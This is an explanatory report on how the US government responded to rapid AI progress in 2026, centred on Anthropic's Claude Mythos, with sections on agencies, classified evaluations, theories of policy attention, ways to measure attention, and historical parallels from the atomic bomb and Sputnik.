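# How governments respond to rapid AI progress: national security priorities, classified tests and briefings

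## What a government has to do when AI capabilities jump

Rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) can leave a government with rules and staff suited to earlier systems. When a new model can do something dangerous or valuable, the executive branch has to learn of it, verify it, brief decision-makers and decide how to respond. In the United States, this work falls to the White House, the departments and the intelligence agencies, and much of it happens in private. In 2026 they had to do it quickly, little more than a year after the vice president had told an international summit to worry less about AI.

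JD Vance spoke at that summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris, on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript of his *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a young industry. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an approving opinion piece by Hodges (2025), quoted him as adding that not all safety concerns "go out the window". A month later, in his *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025), he granted that AI carried risks but still urged Americans to embrace it with optimism.

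Policy followed the speech in June 2025, when the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing centre. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*).

By April 2026, Vance had warned the heads of the largest AI companies on a call that new models could bring cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. He was most worried about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find software flaws on its own. This account comes from unnamed people in *How Anthropic's mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Mint. They said a White House briefing had helped to alarm him.

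Despite the turn, Vance's general view of regulation seems to have changed little. In September 2026 he was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The turn came from new evidence about one capability and the realisation that it threatened places with nobody on staff to defend them.

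### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Older models lose that status as better ones appear, so a law that names today's frontier models will soon fail to cover the most capable ones.

A capability jump is an improvement in AI models large enough to make existing policy outdated. A higher test score alone is not enough. Mythos qualified because its developer judged it too risky for general release and limited it to about 40 companies, as Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* recounts. At the time, federal policy no longer required anyone to test such a model.

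Policy attention is the time, staff, money and authority that a government gives to one issue and so cannot give to others. Principals are the few people who can commit a government: the head of government, cabinet members and their closest advisers. They have very little time, and they learn most of what they know about a model from briefings. A briefing is a written or spoken account of evidence for decision-makers, often given in private. Outsiders tend to see the effects of a briefing well before they learn what was in it.

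A classified evaluation is a model test whose tasks, thresholds or results are secret because they use secret information or would help an attacker. Testers usually also want pre-deployment access, which means that a developer lets a government test a model before release.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that scientists use the term for an AI that outdoes humans at every task. The names of American government bodies since then can therefore mislead, because in them "Super Intelligence" just means AI.

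### The chain of tasks

A government facing a capability jump has seven things to do:

1. Learn that the capability exists. A government that fails here hears of it from the press, or from a victim.
2. Test the claim, since a developer may have reasons to play a model's powers up or down. Testing goes wrong when it measures the wrong skill, or finishes after the model is on sale.
3. Brief the principals. A briefing has failed if they leave it alarmed, or reassured, by something that the evidence does not support.
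4. Decide on a measure, which may be to do nothing. The signs of failure are orders that contradict each other and orders that officials withdraw within weeks.
5. Assign the work to an office with the authority, staff and money to do it. Otherwise several agencies claim the job, or each waits for another.
6. Inform others: the legislature, allied governments and whoever runs the exposed systems. At worst, the water plant gets its warning after the attacker gets the model.
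7. Keep going when the news has moved on. Failure at this stage is quiet, because the order stays in force and nobody pays for it.

In practice, governments do not follow this sequence strictly. Senior officials often decide before the tests are finished, and a decision to restrict a model can make another test necessary.

Most of the failures reporters documented in 2026 came in the later tasks, though this may be only because secrecy hides the early ones. The evidence is mixed on how well the government learns about new capabilities. Anthropic said that it had been discussing Mythos's capabilities with the government. But in June, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive against two newer Anthropic models after Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s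 Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

Government decisions did not always hold. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that military contractors were told to purge Anthropic's products or risk losing all their Pentagon business, then told within a month that they could disregard the instruction for now. Platformer reported that some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models while others were working to spread them through the government.

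Confusion about who was in charge caused practical problems. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies were asking for the model but getting no guidance on whether they could use it. A day later, about two months after the model's release, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials were still considering whether CISA, which defends civilian federal networks, should use the model to scan them.

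Members of Congress also criticized the administration's approach, calling it "ad-hoc" in August, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), an article on the White House's secret safety work with companies.

Informing others is hard even when agencies move quickly. On 2 December 2026, three American cyber offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. They added that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The National Security Agency, one of the three, also issued its own release, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the agency as calling the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". Both statements can be true because an adversary can steal encrypted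 data today and read it years later, so the keepers of long-lived secrets have to hurry while most people do not. A hospital IT manager who read both statements would need someone to explain how they fit together.

The early signs of whether the government can sustain its response concern funding. Executive Order 14409, the main US order of 2026 on frontier models, relies on existing budgets. According to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing paper, the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the new clearinghouse that the order directs it to lead.

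### Who does what

No single American agency covers AI. Each of the bodies below had a mission before Mythos and considers a new model in terms of that mission. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added to the work of several of them.

| Body | Standing job | Part in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Brings the president and the heads of departments together on security questions; its staff prepare the papers | Works with CISA on protecting civilian agencies |
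| National Security Agency (NSA) | Collects foreign communications; protects classified and military networks | Leads the work on a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defends civilian federal networks; advises states, towns and operators of critical infrastructure | Issues binding directives to civilian agencies |
| National Cyber Director | Advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates it from the White House | Led the response to Mythos |
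| Treasury | Runs economic and financial policy and deals with the banks | Leads a clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws and threats |
| Commerce | Controls exports; houses the standards institute NIST and the AI testing centre | Issued the June directive on Anthropic's models |
| Director of National Intelligence | Heads the intelligence agencies; serves as the president's principal intelligence adviser | Leads a new task force on AI, from October |

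The Commerce Department's AI testing centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Its job has stayed much the same. It evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, including before release where it has an agreement with the developer.

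The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, advises ministers and publishes some of its findings. It depends on developers for early access and cannot block a release.

A chart of missions shows little about who has influence. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a team "taking shape on the fly" as two architects of the president's AI policy stepped back or prepared to leave. Four months later, Trump put Jay Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force in the table. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it answers to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton is a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator, and his group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and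 opportunities, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

### How classification works

Classification limits who may read information. In the United States, authorized officials classify information at one of three levels, according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, uses Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Material that would reveal intelligence sources or methods carries further restrictions, and people may read it only in secure rooms. Britain's three levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret.

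A security clearance is a government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a given classification level. Getting one can take months. Need to know is a separate judgement that the person's work requires particular information, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. An adviser who works on AI every day and holds the highest clearance may still have no access to the one relevant test.

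American classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A developer's tests of its own model therefore normally stay unclassified, while a test that the NSA builds from its private knowledge of weaknesses in real systems is classified from the start. The exception is nuclear weapon design, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret no matter who writes it down.

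Suppose, in a case like those Vance described, that an NSA test shows a new model can break into a make of pump controller common in small water plants. The NSA can tell cleared staff at CISA the same day, but the plant's manager and the mayor have no clearance. CISA can ask the NSA for a version with the secret parts removed, or it can tell every plant to install an update without giving the reason and hope that busy managers comply. The rules also let an agency head disclose secrets to uncleared people in an emergency that poses an imminent threat to life. The developer's engineers have a similar problem, because they may learn that their model crossed a threshold but not which tasks it completed, which makes the fault harder to fix.

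Another drawback of secrecy is that government review puts sensitive details about models and cyber threats into federal systems. The Congressional Research Service warned that this could make those systems a target.

### Dates for orientation

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which tells developers to share safety test results with the government.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds it on his first day back in office.
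- 11 February 2025: Vance speaks in Paris.
- June 2025: Commerce renames the US AI Safety Institute.
- April 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Mythos to about 40 companies, and Vance warns the heads of AI firms.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a voluntary government review of new models before release.
- 12 June 2026: Anthropic announces Commerce's order to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and disables both for all customers.
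- 29 September 2026: the White House announces a voluntary accord with AI companies.
- 4 October 2026: Trump names Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force.
- 2 December 2026: the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issue their joint statement on encryption.

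## How to tell whether a government's attention has moved

A president or minister can call AI a priority without the government giving it more time, staff, money or authority. Outsiders can check whether these have increased, though some of the evidence is secret. Political scientists have long studied why governments suddenly take up an issue, and their theories suggest what to look for.

### Why attention moves in bursts

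Governments rarely lack information, but they do lack the capacity to sort it. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argued in *The Politics of Attention* that American policymakers receive far more information than they can use from agencies, lobbyists, researchers and the press, and that its quality ranges from very reliable to poor. Agencies can work on hundreds of subjects at once, but a president or a cabinet can deal with only a few.

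The two authors call the result disproportionate information processing, meaning that governments underreact to most signals and overreact to a few. *Politics of Information* (2012), which builds on the earlier book, describes the mechanism as "error accumulation". Overloaded officials ignore some information, which piles up until it passes a threshold, and then they scramble to catch up. For example, analysts might report every six months that AI models have become slightly better at breaking into computers. No single report justifies a cabinet meeting, but after three years ministers discover that their rules are six reports out of date and rewrite them in a month. This pattern of long stability and short bursts of change is called punctuated equilibrium.

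Budgets provide some of the evidence. An older theory, incrementalism, held that policymakers make small adjustments to what they did before. Jones and Baumgartner pointed out that this works only if policymakers respond to information in proportion to its importance. Yearly changes in spending should then roughly follow a bell curve, but real budgets have more tiny changes and more very large ones than a bell curve predicts. Researchers have not settled how large a change must be to count as a burst. *Explaining Punctuations*, which charts changes in US federal spending from 1947 to 2009, cites one study that set the thresholds at a 20 percent rise and a 15 percent cut. Jones and Baumgartner's own theory began as an account of particular policy areas, and in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005) they extended it into a general model of how governments choose.

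John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why some bursts of attention produce a policy and others produce only talk. He described three largely independent streams: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have already worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. When the streams meet, a policy window opens, and an advocate can attach a ready proposal to a current problem. Windows close quickly, so a government without a ready proposal will often miss its chance. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* lists Kingdon among the scholars who had already noticed that policy mostly changes slowly but sometimes changes abruptly.

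In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that push an issue onto the agenda, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik did in 1957. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that how much the debate changed depended on both the damage and whether an organised group was ready to use the event. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for action after earthquakes, but there was largely no such community for hurricanes.

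*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes a five-stage issue-attention cycle: only experts care about a problem; the public discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution; people realise how much money and sacrifice a solution would take; interest declines; and the issue settles at a low level of attention, with occasional revivals. Interest fades whether or not anyone has solved the problem, but the offices and programmes set up during the excitement often survive and can keep some work going.

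These theories differ on what happens after attention rises. Downs expects it to decline gradually as the costs become clear. Kingdon's window can close suddenly if an election changes who holds office. Jones and Baumgartner expect a burst to establish a new status quo that lasts until the next one. Officials who accept Kingdon's theory should therefore draft proposals before the event, while those who accept Downs's should secure money and deadlines before the public loses interest.

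### Five measures

A measure of attention needs a specific subject, because a government can devote itself to building data centres while ignoring what new models could do to a water plant. It helps to compare each measure with its level a year earlier and to use shares where possible, because the total volume of speeches and documents changes too. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026), for example, measures attention in 28 European parliaments as the percentage of speeches on each of 21 policy topics. The topics are broad, such as macroeconomics, so finding speeches about AI still requires a keyword search.

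The time of heads of government and cabinet members is the scarcest resource and the hardest to observe. One measure is how many meetings, calls and trips they give to the subject, and whether they return to it. The main sources are published diaries, visitor logs and official accounts of meetings, with memoirs some years later. Public schedules overstate ceremonies and leave out secret briefings. Vance's call with AI executives in April 2026, for instance, became public through unnamed sources. Speeches are weak evidence of attention because they take only an hour of a leader's day and commit nobody to anything.

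A government's attention to AI can be measured by how many official documents mention it, and by their rank and wording. An order with deadlines matters more than a strategy, and a strategy more than a speech. In the United States, most of the relevant orders and rules are in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Wording can show a change that the count doesn't. The Congressional Research Service noted an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattacks. Some changes of wording amount to securitization, the presentation of an issue as a threat to survival. Others make the count misleading. Since Trump's order of September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence", a search for "artificial intelligence" could show a fall in attention that never happened.

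Organisation means who is responsible for AI and how close they are to the top of government. Analysts can measure this by counting new offices, full-time posts and participating agencies, using orders, organisation charts and job advertisements. The *AI Index Report 2025*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that 42 US federal departments and agencies issued AI-related regulations in 2024, up from 17 in 2022. New offices can mislead because they are easy to announce, and some have no powers or are existing teams with a new name.

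Budgets approved by the legislature, agency spending and hiring are better evidence than a minister's promises, but they show a change late, since a budget often reflects priorities from a year or two before. The United States publishes totals for its intelligence budgets but almost no breakdown, so outsiders cannot see what the NSA spends on testing AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that many European contract records give the maximum value of a long-term agreement, which can be well above what the government spends.

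The last measure is the obligations a government places on companies, agencies, states or towns through statutes, regulations, orders and contracts. It matters whether these obligations have a deadline and a penalty, and whether anyone enforces them. Voluntary arrangements can be mistaken for duties. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 30 or 60 days for most of its tasks but let AI developers decline the review of their models, which the Congressional Research Service identified as a possible gap. A government can also put effort into removing obligations. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

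When the measures conflict, those that commit money or staff time deserve more weight. If speeches and documents have multiplied but nobody has a new duty, budget or post, the government is talking about the issue more and doing little else.

### How much governments talk about AI

The widest recent count is in *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026). Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments, mostly in lower houses, between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched them with multilingual dictionaries of terms for AI, automation and related technologies. They chose broad terms because they were looking for speeches about AI and work and could discard irrelevant ones later. The shares in the table below therefore include some speeches about older kinds of automation. The 33 parliaments are those with usable records, not a representative sample of the world.

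Stanford HAI searched the records of legislative sessions in 75 countries and territories and counted the sessions that contained the words "artificial intelligence". It counted each session once, so a passing remark counts as much as a full day's debate. Spain had 314 of the 1,889 sessions in 2024, and 18 places had none.

| What the researchers counted | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
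| Share of speeches in 33 parliaments that mention AI or automation | 1.06% (2023) | 1.70% (January to April 2026) | Chueri and Törnberg |
| Legislative sessions that mention AI, 75 countries and territories | 1,557 (2023) | 1,889 (2024) | Stanford HAI |
| AI-related bills proposed in the US Congress | 171 (2023) | 221 (2024) | Stanford HAI |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress | 18 (2022) | 131 (2023), 102 (2025) | Stanford HAI |
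| AI-related US federal regulations, including executive orders | 25 (2023) | 59 (2024), 58 (2025) | Stanford HAI, Stanford HAI |

Legislators are talking about AI more, but it remains a small part of what they discuss. In speeches that linked AI to work, Chueri and Törnberg found that 55.2 percent of the proposed responses were investment and support for adoption, and 21.8 percent were regulation or restriction. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity. The increase in talk should therefore not be read as growing alarm. It also does not reliably lead to laws, as only four of the AI bills in Congress passed in 2024.

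The last row of the table is the closest to a count of executive attention, but the total is not very informative on its own. It was almost identical in 2024 and 2025, even though policy changed direction between those years. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued the most AI regulations of any agency, with 14. In 2025 the Executive Office of the President issued 28, almost half of the total, and several of them aimed to remove or block rules on AI.

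### The United States from ChatGPT to Executive Order 14110

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Eleven months later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the broadest US executive order on AI up to that point.

In between, the White House kept returning to AI. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four leading AI companies there on 4 May 2023, and Biden joined them briefly. In July, Biden announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee also began a series of hearings called "Oversight of AI". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists the hearings, whose subjects ranged from general rules for AI to the future of journalism.

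The order covered safety, privacy, civil rights, jobs and the government's own use of AI. Its strictest part concerned "dual-use foundation models". These were, roughly, models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that suited a wide range of uses. They also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, such as helping to design biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report on how they trained such models, how they protected the finished models and what their safety tests found. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached at the time. The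 order set no pass mark for the safety tests and gave nobody the power to stop a release.

The table below scores attention to the dangers of AI, with ChatGPT's release as the baseline. A 0 means no visible increase, a 1 means a change mainly in words, names or small sums, and a 2 means a repeated or binding change.

| Measure | October 2023 | June 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals' time | 2 | 0 | Repeated meetings under Biden; Vance's Paris speech on opportunity |
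| Documents and wording | 2 | 0 | A long order with deadlines; a new order that treats rules as barriers |
| Organisation | 2 | 1 | A White House AI council and a testing centre; the centre survives under another name |
| Money and staff | 1 | Not known | A hiring drive but no new funds from the order |
| Obligations on others | 2 | 0 | Mandatory reports from developers; revocation |

In the 2023 column, funding is weak evidence that attention moved. A president can create a council by order, but only Congress can appropriate funds, and the testing centre, which the Commerce Department announced two days after the order, started with very little money. Cumulative figures from Stanford HAI imply that federal spending on AI grants and contracts was about $4.0 billion in 2022, $4.9 billion in 2023 and $5.9 billion in 2024. Spending grew about 64 percent in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had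 much effect, then 22 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024. All three years meet the 20 percent threshold for a budget burst, so the threshold is probably a poor guide for a programme that started small. About 86 percent of the 2024 total was grants, so the total is also a doubtful measure of preparation for dangerous models.

The obligations proved insecure. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports from developers, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. The Republican platform that summer had promised to repeal Biden's AI order. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, along with dozens of his other orders. The document opens with complaints about diversity programmes and the border. Three days later, Trump signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial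 Intelligence", an order that, according to Platformer, effectively ended the requirements for safety testing. It also told agencies to suspend or rescind work under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. In May 2025, the administration rescinded a January rule from the Biden administration that extended export controls to the trained weights of some AI models.

The White House was still interested in AI in 2025, but its attention to the dangers disappeared, along with the duties that depended on that attention. The January order required a national action plan within 180 days, and the White House released the plan in July with three more orders. If the table scored attention to AI of every kind, documents and principals' time would both stay at 2 in 2025.

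Of the four theories, Kingdon's fits this case best. ChatGPT made the problem visible, and officials already had proposals, including the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* from October 2022. An election then changed the politics, and the policy window closed in a day. Downs's gradual decline is harder to find, since Congress still heard 102 witnesses on AI in 2025. ChatGPT also doesn't fit Birkland's idea of a focusing event well, because his cases were disasters and ChatGPT was a popular product that had not yet caused one. Jones and Baumgartner would expect more of the 2023 burst to have lasted, but little did apart from the renamed testing centre.

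The Congressional Research Service found that certain tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 resembled those in the order he had rescinded 16 months earlier, though the new order made developers' participation voluntary.

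## How governments reacted to atomic weapons, Sputnik, computer intrusion and gene splicing

Governments had to respond to sudden technological advances long before AI, and the records of four cases are good enough to date each stage of the response. Scientists split the uranium atom in 1938, the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit in 1957, outsiders learned to break into shared computers in the late 1960s, and biologists began joining the genes of different species in 1972. Four dates matter in each case: when the capability existed, when the first warning reached someone who could act on it, when a briefing persuaded a senior decision-maker to act, and when the government set up its first lasting institution or rule.

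### Atomic weapons

Just before Christmas 1938, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus into two roughly equal pieces. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. If unchecked, the reaction becomes an explosion. The physicist Niels Bohr carried the news to the United States in January 1939, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Energy Department's official history.

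Scientists first asked the Army and Navy for research money and got none, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, then helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of the president, delivered the letter, but he could not get a meeting until 11 October because war had broken out in Europe. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the cost, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*.

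Within ten days Roosevelt had a committee at work under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. The physicist Henry Smyth noted in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's first public account of the project, that the committee's report of 1 November 1939 named an atomic bomb as a possibility. The committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The first federal money, $6,000, arrived in February 1940. Universities did most of the research over the next year, and private foundations paid for most of it.

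A small grant was a defensible response in 1939, though it looks feeble now, because the evidence that a bomb was feasible was weak. Only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, seemed likely to make a bomb. In 1940 a single machine of one promising type would have needed 27,000 years to separate a gram of it. Einstein's letter suggested that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. Enrico Fermi, who was running the main chain-reaction experiments, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". The committee was the weaker part of the response, because it depended on the armed forces for money and had no strong figure pressing it to reconsider as physicists learned more.

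In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, the president of the Carnegie Institution, a private research foundation, took less than ten minutes to persuade President Roosevelt to create a National Defense Research Committee with Bush at its head. The committee took over the uranium work and had its own access to funds, as the Department of Energy's *Early Uranium Research* explains. Bush also stopped physicists from publishing on uranium and, for security, barred foreign-born scientists from the committee, including the people who had raised the alarm.

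Bush still had no case for a large programme. He asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review, and in May 1941 its panel told him that a bomb was possible but the date was uncertain, "certainly not before 1945" in Gosling's paraphrase. A second panel in July could not promise any immediate uses.

The change came from Britain, where two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had worked out in 1940 that a small lump of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode. The British government set up a secret group, the MAUD Committee, to check the idea. By July 1941 it had concluded that about ten kilograms would be enough for a bomb that existing aircraft could carry and that could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the findings' influence to their specific plans and to the standing of the scientists, whom Bush and Roosevelt trusted.

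Even this warning nearly failed. In August 1941 Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody seemed to have reacted to the British committee's work. Richard Rhodes recounts in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that Oliphant found Briggs had put the papers in his safe without showing them to his own committee. The draft had reached Bush separately, through his liaison office in London.

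Bush met Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 without waiting for a third Academy panel to check the British results. He summarised the findings, discussed the cost and duration of a project, and stressed how uncertain it all was. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research but not to start production without further approval. That account describes Bush briefing both Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace, whereas *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942), written five months after the meeting, describes Bush and Wallace making the presentation together. Policy questions passed to a group of only five people: Bush, Wallace, the secretary of war, the Army's chief of staff and the chemist James Conant.

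| | October 1939 | October 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried the warning | A friend of the president | The head of the president's science office |
| Size of the bomb | Unknown, perhaps too heavy to fly | About 10 kg of uranium-235, light enough for existing aircraft |
| Time to build it | No estimate | About two years |
| What the messenger wanted | Official contact with the physicists and help with funds | Authority to establish feasibility and cost |
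| The war | Six weeks old in Europe | France defeated, the Soviet Union invaded |

The table shows why the second warning led to a programme when the first had led only to a committee. In 1941 Bush brought Roosevelt a claim that engineers could check, and Bush already had the office and the money to act on the answer. The third Academy panel reported in November that $50 million to $100 million would buy enough separated uranium. Roosevelt returned the papers on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, with a note advising Bush to keep them "in your own safe". The war also mattered, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the briefing.

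The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942. Its first commander, James Marshall, knew no nuclear physics and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted. His superiors handed overall command to Leslie Groves on 17 September, and within two days Groves had moved to buy the land and won a higher priority for materials. On 28 December Roosevelt approved a plan that listed $500 million of spending, but the project eventually cost about $2.2 billion. Gosling argues that no single decision created the project, because each step followed from commitments already made.

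The government acted on the less accurate of two forecasts, which should trouble anyone who writes briefings. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, later than the MAUD scientists' two-year estimate and in line with the Academy panel's disappointing one. The fear behind the effort was also mistaken, because Germany was barely closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

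The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 shocked the American public but not the president. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), published in the CIA's own journal, traces the warnings back three years. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, a CIA official, told his superiors that a satellite was almost certainly feasible within three years and that the United States should launch the first one. A National Security Council paper approved by Eisenhower in May 1955 noted the prestige that would go to whichever country succeeded. Intelligence estimates initially put a Soviet launch as early as 1958, and in March 1957 moved it to before the end of that year. The CIA had an interest in showing that it had not failed, but the declassified papers support its account.

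Eisenhower had chosen not to race. The Army offered to launch a satellite on a rocket it already had, a year earlier than the Navy's Vanguard project. He backed Vanguard, which had better scientific instruments, to keep the programme looking peaceful and to avoid delaying military missiles. He also wanted a scientific satellite to establish that any country could pass over another in space, which would clear the way for spy satellites. Several advisers told him that losing would damage American prestige, and Nelson Rockefeller called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose", but Eisenhower gave little weight to the political risk.

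A rocket able to lift a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, and the Soviet Union had announced a successful intercontinental missile test in August 1957. Eisenhower said on 9 October that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but neither the press nor the public believed him.

In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, the National Security Council ordered studies of fallout shelters. One went to a panel under H. Rowan Gaither, whose briefing came during the alarm that followed the launch. The panel grew to more than ninety members, advisers and staff, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. It widened the question from shelters to the survival of the United States in a nuclear war. Its members wrote that by 1959 Soviet missiles might leave the American bomber force "almost completely vulnerable". "The next two years seem to us critical,"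 they added, in a passage reprinted in Ruhr University Bochum's *Gaither Report, 1957* (1957).

The panel presented its findings to Eisenhower and the council on 7 November. It made 26 recommendations, which it estimated would cost $44 billion over five years, on top of a defence budget of about $38 billion a year. The highest priority was to protect and strengthen the bombers and missiles, at $19 billion. The other $25 billion was for protecting people and cities, mostly from fallout. In a smaller meeting afterwards, Robert Sprague, who had taken over from Gaither, told Eisenhower how few bombers could have taken off on a recent day within the likely warning time.

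Eisenhower accepted part of the panel's assessment but was wary of the cost, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). He asked what share of the national income Americans would accept spending, and whether the panel wanted controls on the economy. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that if the United States built shelters that its European allies could not afford, it could write those allies off. Eisenhower wanted neither panic nor complacency. The council made no decision that day and gave the departments until 15 December to comment.

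The departments' comments show where the briefing had persuaded them. According to the State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*, from January 1958, a tenth of the bomber force, 157 aircraft, could take off within the assumed warning time, and the Air Force planned to raise that to a third, 515 aircraft, by mid-1959. The Defense Department planned 130 intercontinental missiles by mid-1963, rather than the 600 the panel had urged. The departments rejected only one recommendation outright, for blast shelters at bomber bases, but put off several others for further study.

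At the end of the November meeting, Eisenhower had said it would be interesting to test how long its business could stay secret. Less than four weeks later, on 2 December, Aviation Week reported the panel's view of the bomber force, and Chalmers Roberts of the Washington Post published a much fuller account on the 20th. According to minutes that the advocacy group ICAAD has put online, Vice President Nixon said most of the recommendations had already appeared in the Post. He thought publishing them would do little harm, but that publishing the timetable of American weakness would frighten allies. The public argued over the report for 15 years without being able to read it, until the government declassified it in 1973. The Joint Committee on Defense Production later printed it for Congress in *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

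The leak fed the idea of a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. The Gaither panel thought the Soviet Union might have 100 of them ready by late 1959. The CIA's internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) acknowledges that the estimates of the period were far too high. It attributes the scare not to those estimates but to the surge of Soviet tests and the habit of comparing what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States planned to build. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, adds Soviet secrecy and boasting, limited intelligence and biased analysis to the causes, and concludes that the real gap favoured the United States.

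Eisenhower had evidence against the Sputnik scare but could not make it public. Since July 1956 the U-2, a secret CIA aircraft, had been photographing the Soviet Union from heights that Soviet fighters could not reach. The pictures had already dispelled an earlier panic about Soviet bombers. When the CIA lowered its bomber figures that November without explaining why, some members of Congress suspected the White House of understating the threat to save money. Defending the new figures properly would have meant admitting to illegal flights and revealing to Moscow what the cameras could see.

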